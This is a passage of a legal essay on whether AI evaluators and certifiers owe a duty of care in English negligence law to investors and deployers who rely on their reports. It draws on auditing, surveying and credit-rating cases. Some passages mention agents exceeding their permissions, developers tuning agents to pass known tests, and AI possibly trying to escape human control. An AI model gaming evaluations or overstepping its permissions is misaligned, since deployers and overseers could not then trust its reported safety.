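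These interviews help an evaluator's case somewhat, because a document written for fellow specialists does not look like one written to price shares. But the interviewees' listed roles are all in designing, writing, delivering or studying evaluations, so the interviews do not show how often investors use the reports. Who typically reads these reports is also weak evidence of whom a particular report was meant to reach. If a developer commissioned one for a funding round, it would not matter that most others go to engineers.

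### Purposes set by law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. As passed, it requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, including how it uses third parties to assess those risks and its precautions against them. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved. The state's Attorney General enforces these duties through civil penalties.

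SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It excludes lost equity value from property damage. That exclusion would make it very hard for an investor to argue that an evaluation under SB 53 was meant to protect shareholders' money.

New York's RAISE Act is also mainly about what developers must tell the public and the state about severe risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's approach, and it takes effect in January 2027.

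The European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. The developer gives the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model, along with any available reports from the external evaluators. The public may get only a summary. The purpose is to help the developer and its regulator judge risks to the public, and the known recipient is the AI Office. An investor who obtained the full report would not be one of its intended readers.

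Evaluators can draw a fairly strong argument from these three texts. Touche Ross at least knew that the law required Fidelity to send the audit report to every shareholder, and Caparo still lost. Neither the American Acts nor the European code singles out shareholders as readers of an AI evaluation.

Still, these texts set only a minimum. A developer can commission one set of tests both to satisfy a regulator and to reassure a venture fund, and an evaluator who accepts both tasks is answerable for both purposes. The texts also cover only the largest developers, so for the many smaller companies that sell agents to hospitals and offices, the engagement terms and the parties' dealings will matter most.

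### How purpose limits the losses

The report's purpose also determines how much an investor who wins a claim can recover. In *South Australia Asset Management Corporation v York Montague* (1996) (*SAAMCO*), Lord Hoffmann imagined a mountaineer who asks a doctor about his knee before an expedition. The doctor carelessly says that the knee is fit. The mountaineer goes and is hurt in an accident unrelated to his knee. He would have stayed at home if the doctor had told him the truth, but the doctor is not liable, because the injury would have happened even if the knee had been fit.

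The UK Supreme Court revised this approach in *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021). The society, a small mutual lender, sold fixed-rate mortgages and bought interest-rate swaps to protect itself if rates moved. In 2006 its auditors, Grant Thornton, carelessly advised that it could use hedge accounting, a method that kept most of the sharp yearly changes in the swaps' value out of its accounts. Relying on this advice, the society bought more swaps. When the error emerged in 2013, its corrected accounts showed too little capital to satisfy its regulator, and it closed the swaps early at a cost of more than £32 million.

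The trial judge and the Court of Appeal rejected the main claim because they thought the loss resulted from falling interest rates, for which the auditors had not taken responsibility. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Lord Hodge and Lord Sales, writing for the majority, held that the scope of a professional's duty depends on its purpose, judged objectively by the reason the advice is given. The society had needed to know whether it could hold these swaps and still have enough regulatory capital. It could not, and it lost money as a result, which was the risk the advice was meant to address. After deductions, including a 50% reduction for its own negligence, the society recovered about £13.4 million.

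The society was Grant Thornton's client, so nobody disputed that there was a duty. The decision matters to investors because a court that finds an evaluator owed them a duty will then ask what risk the report was meant to guard against. Suppose a fund pays £50 million for shares in the developer of the office agent, relying on the evaluator's careless statement that the agent stays within its permissions. If the truth had been known, the shares would have been worth £38 million. A slump in AI shares then cuts their value by another £8 million, leaving the fund £20 million down. Even if the evaluator owed it a duty of care, the fund should expect to recover no more than £12 million, unless the evaluator had also agreed to advise on whether AI shares were a good investment.

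### Investors and lenders the auditors knew about

Evaluators will often know who a developer's investors are, particularly when the developer is a private company with a few large backers. Four cases decided between 1989 and 2007 show how little this knowledge does by itself to establish a duty of care, and what else a claimant must prove.

In *Al Saudi Banque v Clarke Pixley* (1989), ten banks had lent money to a finance company that went into liquidation, deeply insolvent. Although the auditors knew when they signed their reports which banks were already lending and how much each was owed, Mr Justice Millett held that they owed no duty to any of the banks, because they had neither sent the banks the reports nor known or intended that the company would. An auditor can know that a lender exists without knowing that it will receive a particular report for a particular decision.

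*Morgan Crucible v Hill Samuel* (1990) had a different outcome from *Caparo* because of when the defendants made their statements. Morgan Crucible had announced a takeover bid for First Castle Electronics. First Castle's directors and advisers resisted with circulars to its shareholders, which referred to the company's earlier accounts and included a profit forecast. Morgan Crucible increased its offer, won control and then alleged that the figures had been careless and misleading. Mr Justice Hoffmann thought *Caparo* ruled out the claim. The Court of Appeal allowed it to proceed because the defendants were speaking after an identified bidder had appeared, and arguably intended that bidder to rely on what they said. The court decided only that the claim was arguable, not that such a bidder would win at trial.

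The Court of Appeal's *Galoo Ltd v Bright Grahame Murray* (1993) is more useful because one investor made several different investments. In February 1987, Hillsdown Holdings agreed to buy 51% of Gamine, which owned all of Galoo, for 5.2 times Galoo's net profits as shown in a set of completion accounts. The agreement required the auditors of both companies to calculate the profits and deliver the accounts to Hillsdown. Over the next six years Hillsdown lent the two companies more than £30 million, and in 1991 it agreed to buy a further 44.3% of Gamine. It later alleged that the companies had been worthless all along and that careful auditors would have discovered this.

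The auditors applied to have the claims struck out before trial. The Court of Appeal let Hillsdown continue with its claim over the original purchase, since the auditors knew that the parties would use their figures to set the price. It struck out the claims over the loans and the second purchase. The court held that an auditor owes a duty to a particular lender or bidder if the auditor is expressly made aware that this lender or bidder may rely on the accounts without independent inquiry, and intends them to do so. Hillsdown had not alleged that either condition was met for the later transactions.

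Hillsdown argued that auditors need to know only the type of transaction, and that its second purchase was the same type as its first. The argument is reasonable, because the buyer, the company and the auditors were the same both times. But the later audits were ordinary annual ones, and nobody had told the auditors that Hillsdown would rely on them when buying more shares. An investor who joins a developer's funding round in 2026 and invests again in 2027 would face the same problem, even if it had a good claim over its first investment.

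The fourth case, *MAN v Freightliner*, is the hardest for investors. In March 2000, the German truck maker MAN bought ERF, a British truck maker, from Western Star for £65.3 million. Steven Ellis, who worked in ERF's finance department, had been falsifying its accounts for years. An investigation later found a £100 million hole in ERF's balance sheet. MAN sued Freightliner, which had taken on Western Star's liabilities. Freightliner then tried to pass the loss on to ERF's auditors, Ernst & Young.

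Before Ernst & Young signed the 1999 audit report, they knew that Western Star was negotiating with MAN and wanted the accounts quickly so that MAN could consider them. CMS's *Auditors and third party liability* explains why the trial judge nevertheless found no duty of care. No communication between Western Star and the auditors had indicated that Western Star would rely on the accounts for a particular purpose in the negotiations, and the auditors had given no assurance that it could. The judge accepted that such reliance was foreseeable but held that the auditors were still doing an ordinary annual audit.

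The Court of Appeal dismissed Freightliner's appeal in 2007. Ellis had taken part in meetings with MAN and lied about the accounts, and Freightliner's liability arose from those lies. According to HSF Kramer, Lord Justice Chadwick held that "something more" than foresight was needed, and that Ernst & Young had not assumed responsibility for what a dishonest employee might do with their figures. He thought the auditors did owe Western Star a duty to protect it from the consequences of the promises about the accounts in the sale contract itself, but that duty could not help Freightliner because of how its claim had developed.

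Lawyers disagree about what the "something more" is. CMS take the trial decision to mean that an auditor should normally have intended the outsider to rely on the accounts, though a court might sometimes find an assumption of responsibility without that intention. HSF Kramer think the appeal moved the question away from intention, and that the auditor must have given the recipient some objectively identifiable indication that it could rely on the statement for its purpose. HSF Kramer's reading fits better with Lord Hoffmann's objective test. On that reading, what evaluators write to investors, or allow developers to tell investors on their behalf, may matter more than what they know.

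### Four investors in the same developer

Suppose four investors have read the evaluator's careless report that the office agent stays within its permissions, and all four lose money on shares in the agent's developer.

An investor who read the report on the evaluator's website and then bought shares on the stock market through a broker would almost certainly lose a claim against the evaluator. The evaluator did not know of the purchase and could not have distinguished this buyer from anyone else with an internet connection. A jump in the share price on the day of publication would not help the investor, since it would prove only that the evaluator could have foreseen that investors would read the report.

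The investor's best reply is that the evaluator wrote for the public, while Touche Ross wrote for Fidelity's members. Lord Oliver said that the adviser may know the purpose in general terms. But informing the public about safety is a different purpose from helping people choose shares, and "the public" is hardly an ascertainable class.

**A subscriber to a public offering** buys new shares from the developer itself, which has issued a prospectus. If the prospectus does not mention the evaluation, the subscriber's position is little better than the market buyer's. But if the developer asked to quote the evaluation in the prospectus and the evaluator agreed, the evaluator knew that the developer would use the findings to sell shares, and knew the class of people who would receive them.

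*Al-Nakib Investments v Longcroft* (1990) supports this distinction. The claimant had bought some shares by subscribing under a prospectus and others on the market. The judge struck out its negligence claim over the market purchases, because the prospectus existed to invite subscriptions, but the claim over the subscribed shares went ahead. A class of subscribers may run to many thousands, though their combined losses cannot exceed what they paid for the offering. An evaluator that never agreed to the quotation would have a good answer, because it did not choose to address these people. (Liability under the legislation on prospectuses is a separate matter.)

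A venture fund might see the report in a data room, a collection of confidential documents that a company opens to potential investors. The success of the fund's claim would probably depend on what the evaluator knew and when.

If the developer told the evaluator at the outset that it needed the report for a funding round, the fund has a good case on both purpose and recipient. The evaluator need not have known the fund's name, since the bank in *Hedley Byrne* did not know who was asking about its customer. But if the evaluator tested the agent to help the developer decide whether to release it, and the developer later put the report in the data room without telling the evaluator, the fund is one of the strangers whom Lord Justice Denning excluded from the duty of care in *Candler*.

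The difficult case lies between these two. In it, the evaluator is finishing a report for the release decision when the developer's finance director asks for it by Friday because investors are waiting. Ernst & Young received much the same message about the 1999 accounts, and the trial judge did not think it was enough. The fund can answer that Freightliner was suing as the seller's successor for a loss caused by an employee's lies, whereas the fund is a buyer that relied on the report itself. It can also answer that an annual audit is required whether or not the company is for sale, so the request did not change what Ernst & Young were doing. An evaluator with no statutory task is freer to refuse or to restrict who sees the report.

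I would expect this fund to lose if the evaluator merely sent the report on time.

The fund's claim would have a better chance if the evaluator added a summary for investors, or lifted a confidentiality clause so that the fund could read the findings, because the evaluator would then be responding to the fund's purpose.

**One fund questioned the evaluator before investing.** It told the evaluator what it was planning and asked whether the tests covered the version of the agent that customers now use. The evaluator answered, without checking, that they did. This fund has the strongest of the four claims. The evaluator knew who was asking and why, as First Castle's advisers did in *Morgan Crucible*, and its reply supplies the communication missing in *MAN*.

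The duty would cover only what the evaluator said in its answer. If the evaluator said that it had tested the current version, it took responsibility for that statement, and perhaps for the findings that the fund would then naturally apply to that version. It did not vouch for the developer's revenue or for the agent's resistance to hackers. A court would also be slower to find that a duty arose from an offhand remark at a conference than from a written reply to a fund's investment committee. An evaluator that wants to avoid the risk can decline to answer and refer the fund to the published report.

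### METR's reports during Anthropic's share sale

METR published its November 2026 reports on Anthropic while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) analysed the company's American registration document on 28 October, the day before METR's access ended. The document did not yet give a share price. On 5 November, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, along with its review of part of the company's August risk report.

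Investors had an obvious interest in the findings. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised them. In their main analysis, which used an index combining many benchmarks, scores had been rising at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's subjective estimate was that roughly 80% of the speed-up in October was due to AI.

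METR also thought Anthropic's public risk report had understated the speed-up. According to Brinsa, the company described the speed-up in August as significant but short of a doubling. The report's confidential version put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

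In Mowshowitz's reading, the registration document makes AI that improves AI the core of Anthropic's business plan and claims that the company will lose to its rivals without it. If that is right, the value of the shares might depend on what METR was measuring, and METR could hardly deny it was foreseeable that investors would read the results. On 10 November Anthropic told investors in an amended filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

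METR and Anthropic state purposes related to safety and public accountability. METR describes its work as informing the public about the risks and capabilities of AI. Its president told a Senate subcommittee in September that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems doing (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Anthropic says it wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. None of these statements mentions people deciding whether to buy shares.

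The access terms do not show an investment purpose either, and they changed quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's review of another part of the August report, appeared on 20 October. It describes itself as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Anthropic could redact the November reports but could not veto them. A court would therefore have to look at the terms for the particular report an investor relied on, even if the same evaluator had reviewed the same company a fortnight earlier.

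METR did not tell anyone that the estimate was suitable for valuing Anthropic. An investor could point out that METR expected readers to believe it. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". But METR was addressing readers in general, about conclusions on AI progress and risk.

The state of the science also counts against reading an investment purpose into such reports. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written by a METR researcher in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A court would need clear evidence before concluding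 that an evaluator working under those conditions had accepted responsibility for the price of a company's shares.

If English law applied, someone who bought Anthropic shares because of the November reports would probably fail on both the reports' purpose and their intended recipients, for much the same reasons that Caparo did. The result could be different if Anthropic quoted METR's findings in its offering documents with METR's agreement, or if METR answered questions from a fund that had explained its plans.

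## Deployers: reports and certificates made to be shown to customers

Caparo lost because it used Fidelity's accounts to price a takeover, while the auditors had checked them for the annual meeting. A deployer can often argue that it used an evaluation for the purpose the evaluator had in mind, because developers commission some reports, and most certificates, to persuade customers to buy. A hospital that buys an agent after seeing such a certificate has used the certificate as the developer intended.

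The deployer also buys the agent the evaluator tested. An investor buys shares in the developer, and their price depends on revenue, competition and market sentiment as well as on whether the agent stays within its permissions. The hospital mainly wants to know whether it can safely give the agent access to its records.

### The surveyor and the house buyer

The best English authority for a deployer is *Smith v Eric S Bush*, which the House of Lords decided in 1989, less than a year before *Caparo*. Mrs Smith wanted to buy a house in Norwich and applied to the Abbey National building society for a mortgage. By law the society had to obtain a written valuation before lending. She paid the society an inspection fee of £36.89, and it hired the surveyors Eric S Bush.

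In *Smith v Eric S Bush (a firm)*, reported in Estates Gazette, a surveyor valued a house at £16,500 and said it needed no essential repairs. He had noticed that somebody had removed the first-floor chimney breasts, but he did not check what was holding up the chimneys above. The building society sent Mrs Smith a copy of his report, and she bought the house for £18,000 without a survey of her own. Eighteen months later, bricks from the chimneys fell through the roof into the main bedroom. The trial judge awarded her a little under £4,400.

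The surveyors conceded that they would have owed her a duty of care but for a disclaimer, which the Lords did not allow them to rely on. The Lords thought the concession was right, and they had to decide the point in a second appeal heard with hers. Mr and Mrs Harris had paid £22 to Wyre Forest District Council, whose own valuer missed serious settlement in a house in Kidderminster. The council never showed the couple his report, but it offered them a loan of £8,505 and listed two minor repairs, and they inferred from this that the house was sound. The Lords held that the valuer owed them a duty of care too.

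The Harrises won even though the valuer's opinion reached them only through the council's decision to lend. This matters to a deployer that sees only a badge on the developer's website or a line in a sales document. Lord Jauncey agreed with the result only with hesitation, because the trial judge had made no finding that this valuer knew the couple were likely to rely on him.

The judges explained the duty in different ways. Lord Templeman called the relationship "akin to contract", since the buyer's money had paid for the valuation. Lord Jauncey saw no room for a contract between Mrs Smith and surveyors who already had one with the society. He relied on four things the surveyors knew from the outset:

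- The society would show Mrs Smith the report.
- She would probably rely on it without getting another valuation.
- She would be likely to lose money if the valuation was too high.
- She had paid the society a sum towards their fee.

Knowing all this, they could have turned the job down.

Lord Griffiths put more weight on probability. Surveyors knew that about 90% of buyers relied on the lender's valuation. He accepted that its purpose was to advise the lender, and he had considerable doubts about extending the duty to someone the adviser did not mean to guide. He therefore said that if advice was not given for the recipient to act on, a duty arises only where the adviser knows it is highly probable that some other identifiable person will act on it.

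This is a little hard to reconcile with *Caparo*. Parliament required the valuation in order to protect the building society's depositors, much as it required the audit in order to help Fidelity's members, yet Lord Templeman did not think the statutory purpose ruled out a duty to the buyer. The most likely explanation is that the surveyor knew of a specific buyer and a specific house, while the auditors knew only that somebody might bid. On that view, an evaluator that tests an agent to satisfy a regulator could still owe a duty to a hospital that it knows is waiting for the result.

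The duty was also narrow. Lord Griffiths and Lord Jauncey would not have extended it to later owners of the house. Lord Griffiths added that the house was modest, so the sum at stake could not be very great. For expensive or commercial property, Lord Jauncey was less ready to infer that the valuer knew the buyer would rely on the valuation.

### How far a deployer resembles Mrs Smith

A deployer can most easily show that the evaluator knew of both the buyer and the purchase. If the developer tells the evaluator that a particular hospital will read the report before signing a contract, the evaluator knows both. If the developer has forty prospective customers, the hospital must argue that they form an ascertainable class, which Lord Oliver's second condition in *Caparo* allows.

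The fee is harder to match, because deployers rarely pay evaluators. Some of their money reaches the evaluator, but only because developers, like any supplier, pass on their costs in their prices. A hospital comes closer to paying the evaluator if its contract requires the developer to obtain an evaluation and adds the cost to the hospital's bill. Payment is probably not essential after *Hedley Byrne*, but Lord Devlin treated it in that case as very good evidence that an adviser knows someone is relying on the advice. A deployer that paid nothing needs other evidence of that knowledge, such as emails between the evaluator and the developer's sales staff.

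A large hospital looks least like Mrs Smith, who was buying a modest house, in its ability to protect itself. It employs lawyers and computer specialists, and it can ask the developer for a warranty. A two-partner dental practice that buys the same agent to manage appointments is more like her. It cannot test the agent itself, and a second £200,000 evaluation would make no sense for a purchase of that size. But AI has no equivalent of the 90% figure, so even the dentists would have to prove that the evaluator knew customers like them relied on its work.

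The size of the loss is a further difficulty for large and small deployers alike. House buyers usually recover the difference between what they paid and what the house was worth, so the price roughly caps the damages. But an agent that costs £150,000 a year can cause £4 million of disruption, as in the hospital example, so Lord Griffiths's reassurance that the amount could not be very great does not apply.

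### A rating made for buyers

The Australian case *ABN AMRO Bank v Bathurst Regional Council* (2014) involved a much larger transaction. Thirteen councils in New South Wales lost more than 90% of the money they had put into investment notes that the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) had rated AAA, its highest grade. The case is believed to be the first in which a court gave judgment against a rating agency for negligence and misleading conduct, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* (2015).

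The councils were investors, but their position resembled a deployer's because they bought the product that S&P had assessed. The bank ABN Amro had invented the product in 2006. The trial judge, Jagot (2012), agreed in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* with a description of it as "grotesquely complicated". In effect, buyers sold insurance against companies defaulting on their debts, with an exposure of up to fifteen times their stake. When the notes lost value, the scheme raised its exposure towards that limit to win the money back. ABN Amro compared this to a gambler who doubles the bet after each loss. If the value fell below a tenth of the original investment, the scheme closed and buyers lost almost everything.

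S&P could justify a AAA rating only if it simulated the notes' performance, usually 100,000 times, and the notes failed to meet their obligations in fewer than 0.728% of the runs. ABN Amro employed two former S&P staff and had a good idea of how S&P would build its model. It worked out assumptions under which the notes would pass, then pressed S&P to adopt them.

S&P was careless at several points. In five written messages, ABN Amro told it that the average volatility of the market index behind the notes had been 15%. The true figure was about 28%, which S&P could easily have calculated, but it relied on the bank's figure. S&P also assumed that the price of default insurance would tend towards a low level for one year and a higher level for the next nine. The notes would have failed the AAA test if S&P had assumed two low years, and Jagot found no rational basis for assuming only one.

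The notes sold to the councils had an even weaker basis, because S&P did not model them at all. It treated them as a copy of an earlier issue, even though it had by then decided that the volatility assumption should be 25%, and the notes would have failed at that level. The market had also moved, so at that day's actual insurance prices the notes would have failed even with volatility at 15%.

AI evaluators could make very similar mistakes. A developer that knows which tests are coming can tune its agent to pass them. An evaluator may accept the developer's own figure for how often the agent attempts a forbidden action, or extend a certificate to a new version because the developer calls it a minor update. An evaluator might plead that the developer misled it. S&P could have said the same of ABN Amro, but it was still careless because the figure it accepted from ABN Amro was so easy to check.

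On appeal, S&P accepted that the rating was flawed but argued that it had owed the buyers no duty of care. Three judges unanimously rejected that argument on 6 June 2014. The trial judge had found that ABN Amro obtained the rating to give to potential investors, as CLMR's *Federal Court Ruling a Landmark Decision Against Credit Ratings Agency* explains, and that S&P had authorised the bank to do so. According to Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014), the appeal judges observed that S&P's rating was the only information available on the notes' creditworthiness. They limited the duty to taking reasonable care in forming and expressing an opinion on that creditworthiness.

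S&P's main objection was indeterminate liability. It publishes tens of thousands of opinions that almost anyone can read, and it did not know who would buy these notes. According to *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal* (Clarke and Edwards, 2014), the court answered that only people who bought the notes could sue. S&P could work out from the size of the issue and the minimum subscription that there would be no more than 80 buyers. Its exposure would last only while it kept the rating in place, or for the notes' ten-year term.

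This partly supplies the principled line between claimants that the Lords could not find in *Caparo*. The Australian court drew the line around people who bought the rated product. A court could likewise include customers who bought a certified agent and exclude journalists, rival developers and stock-market investors who had read the same certificate.

But the size of the AI class would be much less certain. A developer can sell its agent to ten thousand customers, and each may lose far more than it paid, whereas a buyer of the notes could lose only its investment. An evaluator could restore some certainty by limiting its certificates to named customers, one version of the agent or a fixed period.

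### Who paid the councils

Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), a firm that sold investments to councils, had bought A$45 million of the notes and resold about A$16 million of them to the thirteen councils. S&P downgraded the notes in February 2008. LGFS's investment policy barred it from holding them at the lower rating, so it sold its remaining notes to its parent company and lost nearly A$16 million. Jagot ordered S&P and ABN Amro to each bear half of that loss. LGFS had also misled the councils, so she divided the councils' losses equally among the three firms.

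The appeal court changed the second division. Naharnet's *Australian Court Upholds Landmark S&P Derivatives Case* reports that the three defendants became 100% liable for the councils' losses instead of 33% each, and that the councils' lawyers and funder put the likely recovery at about A$25 million with interest. Jones Day still gives S&P's share for negligence as a third, probably because the councils also had claims under statute. According to the Federal Court of Australia, the appeal judges let a defendant limit its liability to a share only where the statutory claim rested on one particular section about misleading conduct.

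English law is harsher on defendants in this respect. A claimant can generally recover its whole loss from any one of several defendants who negligently caused it, and that defendant must then seek contributions from the others. If the developer is insolvent, the evaluator may have to pay the developer's share as well as its own.

### Whether English judges would follow Bathurst

*Bathurst* does not bind English courts, though they may find it persuasive. Clarke and Edwards think the Australian principles are largely similar to the English ones, but doubt that an English court would reach the same result so readily. The Australian appeal judges repeatedly stressed that the buyers could not "second-guess" the rating, without directly asking whether it was reasonable to depend on the rating alone. Clarke and Edwards cite an English judge's view that default risk is the one thing a sophisticated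 investor should be treated as having judged for itself. They suggest that a buyer that cannot judge it could pay an adviser or invest elsewhere.

CMS's *Financial lines* also reads the decision as making a duty much harder to establish where the buyers are sophisticated or the product is fairly simple. S&P complained that Australian law now conflicted with US and European law.

These doubts apply only partly to AI. A hospital can try an agent on dummy records before buying it, which nobody could do with a ten-year note. But a short trial may not reveal that the agent exceeds its permissions once in fifty thousand tasks, and an outside evaluation is useful largely because it might find such faults.

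### The certified payment processor

In the American case *Merrick Bank v Savvis*, the bank was in a position closer to a deployer's because it used the service that the defendant had certified. Merrick handled card payments for merchants and used the processor CardSystems Solutions. In 2004 the security firm Savvis certified that CardSystems met Visa's requirements for protecting cardholders' data. Hackers later stole card details from CardSystems, which had been storing data it should not have kept. Merrick put its losses at about $16 million. It had no contract with Savvis, so it sued in negligence, alleging that it relied on the certification.

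In 2010 a federal court in Arizona refused to dismiss the bank's claim against Savvis. A court deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling shows only that the bank had an arguable case. No reported judgment appears to have decided whether Savvis had been careless or had to pay.

The claim would be much the same if the agent in the hospital example replaced CardSystems. A specialist would still have certified a supplier's system against a published standard, and a customer would still have trusted that system with sensitive data. The certifier could easily have foreseen that customers would care about the result, since banks that process card payments are the obvious audience for a certificate about card security.

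### Certificates for AI systems

Deployers can learn different things from the three types of AI certificate or report now aimed at customers. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. A certification body examines the organisation's policies, risk assessments and allocation of responsibility, but does not test whether a particular agent behaves safely. A hospital that treated the certificate as proof that an agent stays within its permissions would have misread it. Its claim against the certifier would probably fail on the scope of the duty, even if the certifier had been careless.

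The terms these bodies work under are more helpful to deployers. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, states that the aim of certification is to give all parties confidence, and it includes the certified organisation's customers among the interested parties. A certifier working under it would struggle to argue that customers' reliance was not part of the purpose of certification. It could still argue that "all parties" is too broad to be an ascertainable class.

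AIUC-1 is more specific, as it applies to AI agents themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for agents, launched the standard in 2025 and promotes it to businesses deciding whether to adopt an agent. It covers security, safety, reliability and data privacy, among other things, and certification involves technical tests of the agent as well as a review of the developer's controls. A deployer that relied on an AIUC-1 certificate would therefore have a better argument that the certifier had addressed its actual concern than a deployer with only an ISO certificate.

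Accountants are entering the field too. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, their work on AI systems is likely to resemble System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports, in which an American accountant examines the controls at a company that provides services to others. Carrie Kostelec of the American Institute of CPAs expects accountants to examine how a system functions mainly at developers, and governance at deployers. She calls the work "still very much an emerging area".

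A SOC 2 report is for restricted use, and its wording usually limits it to the company and other specified parties, who may include existing and prospective customers with enough knowledge to understand it. A SOC 3 report covers similar ground in less detail and is, in the journal's words, "a general-use report". Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware says most firms create something like a summary SOC 3 when presenting results to customers.

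Restricting who may read a SOC 2 report could work against the accountant. Accountants do this partly to avoid claims from strangers, but if the permitted readers include prospective customers, the restriction also shows that the accountant expected them to use the report. A hospital among those readers has a stronger argument for a duty of care than one that found the SOC 3 summary on the developer's website, even if the accountant made the same mistake in both.

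Supkis Cheek also describes a "scope negotiation" before the work begins, in which the vendor considers which risks it needs to address and so influences the examiner's criteria. An evaluator that carefully answers a narrow question is not negligent merely because a customer needed a wider one answered. The document's name may also make little difference. Journal of Accountancy quotes Supkis Cheek as preferring "evaluation report" because some places regulate the word "assurance", but a judge would be more interested in what the evaluator examined and for whom.

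### A council, a hospital and a bank

A city council, a hospital and a bank each buy the office agent because an evaluator carelessly reported that it stays within its permissions. Each loses money when the agent exceeds them.

The council read a research report on the evaluator's website. The evaluator had tested the agent on its own initiative, as METR did with the DeepSeek and Qwen models, and had no client with something to sell. The council used the report to decide whether the agent was safe, so its purpose helps its claim slightly more than if it had used the report to pick shares. But the evaluator knew no more about the council than about a stock-market buyer, so the claim would very probably fail. The claim would be stronger if the evaluator had written guidance for a group of public bodies that it knew were about to choose an agent.

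During procurement, the developer gave the hospital a confidential report. If the evaluator had agreed that the hospital could read it before deciding whether to buy, the hospital's position is close to those of Mr Candler and Mrs Smith. A confidentiality agreement signed by the developer, the evaluator and the hospital would be excellent evidence of this, because it would name the hospital and probably state why it wanted the report. If a salesperson forwarded the report without permission, the hospital is a stranger to the evaluator, even if it read the findings carefully.

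Suppose the hospital bought the agent to plan staff rotas and a year later gave it access to prescriptions. Even with permission, the evaluator would owe a duty only for the rota planning, under the limits Lord Justice Denning set in *Candler*.

The bank's tender says it will not buy any agent without a particular certificate. Its claim has the clearest link between the carelessness and the loss, since a careful evaluator would have refused the certificate and the bank would not have bought the agent. The claim is also strong on the certificate's purpose, because certifiers charge developers for certificates that customers demand. It is weaker on the recipient's identity. If the certifier never heard of the tender, the bank must persuade an English court to accept buyers of the certified agent as a class, as the Australian judges accepted buyers of the rated notes.

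Under current English law, the hospital with permission probably has the strongest claim of the three, because the evaluator knew exactly who would read the report. The bank could put itself in much the same position by questioning the certifier before signing.

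## Reliance without checking, and disclaimers

The hospital that read a confidential report with the evaluator's permission meets the two conditions that Caparo could not, because the evaluator knew who would read the report and why. The hospital must still show that the evaluator knew, or should have realised, that the hospital was likely to act on the report without making its own inquiries. It must also show that it did act on the report and lost money as a result.

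Whether the hospital acted on the report is mostly a matter of evidence. The hospital needs a witness who read the report before the contract was signed, and preferably a board paper or procurement score that refers to the report. If the hospital had already chosen the agent and merely filed the report, it did not rely on the report. The condition about independent inquiry is harder to meet, because courts ask both whether the adviser expected the reader to rely on the report and whether the reader was entitled to do so.

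### The solicitor's email

The leading authority is the UK Supreme Court's *Steel and another v NRAM Limited* (2018), a Scottish appeal usually called *NRAM v Steel*. The lender Northern Rock had lent about £1.2 million to a company, Headway, secured on three units of a business park. Headway wanted to sell one unit, and Northern Rock agreed to release it from the security in return for a repayment of £495,000. The evening before the sale, Headway's solicitor, Jane Steel, emailed Northern Rock that Headway was paying off the whole loan. She attached documents giving up the security on all three units. Nobody had suggested this to her, and she could not explain the email when she gave evidence seven years later.

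The manager with authority to approve the release read the email the next morning and forwarded it within a minute, without reading the attachments or looking at the file. Northern Rock signed the documents that day. Headway later went into liquidation, and Northern Rock lost almost £370,000.

The trial judge dismissed Northern Rock's claim against Steel and her firm, two of the three judges on the first appeal allowed it, and the Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the trial judge. Lord Wilson held that a claimant must show both that it was reasonable to rely on the statement and that its maker should reasonably have foreseen the reliance. Northern Rock failed on both points. It had proposed the terms of the deal itself and could have checked them in moments. Lord Wilson knew of no case in which someone had assumed responsibility for a careless statement about "a fact wholly within the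 knowledge of the representee" (the person who received the statement).

Steel was also acting for the other side, and the court thought it presumptively inappropriate for one party to rely on the other's solicitor. An evaluator differs from such a solicitor even when the developer pays it, because customers have no use for an outside opinion that merely argues the developer's case.

Commercial investors have more reason to worry about a passage Lord Wilson quoted from *James McNaughton Paper Group v Hicks Anderson* (1990), another failed claim against a company's accountants. Lord Justice Neill said there that a reader in an arm's-length business dealing may struggle to prove it was entitled to act without independent advice.

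### What a deployer can check

Most of an evaluator's findings are much harder to check than the facts in Northern Rock's file. Brundage and colleagues point out that the people most affected by frontier AI can do little to scrutinise it, because much of the relevant detail is confidential and takes an expert to interpret. They want auditors to have access that includes the inner workings of models, training processes and interviews with staff. A hospital could not get any of this by asking. It could run the agent itself, but repeating thousands of tests takes computing power and specialists, and a hospital that had both might not need the report.

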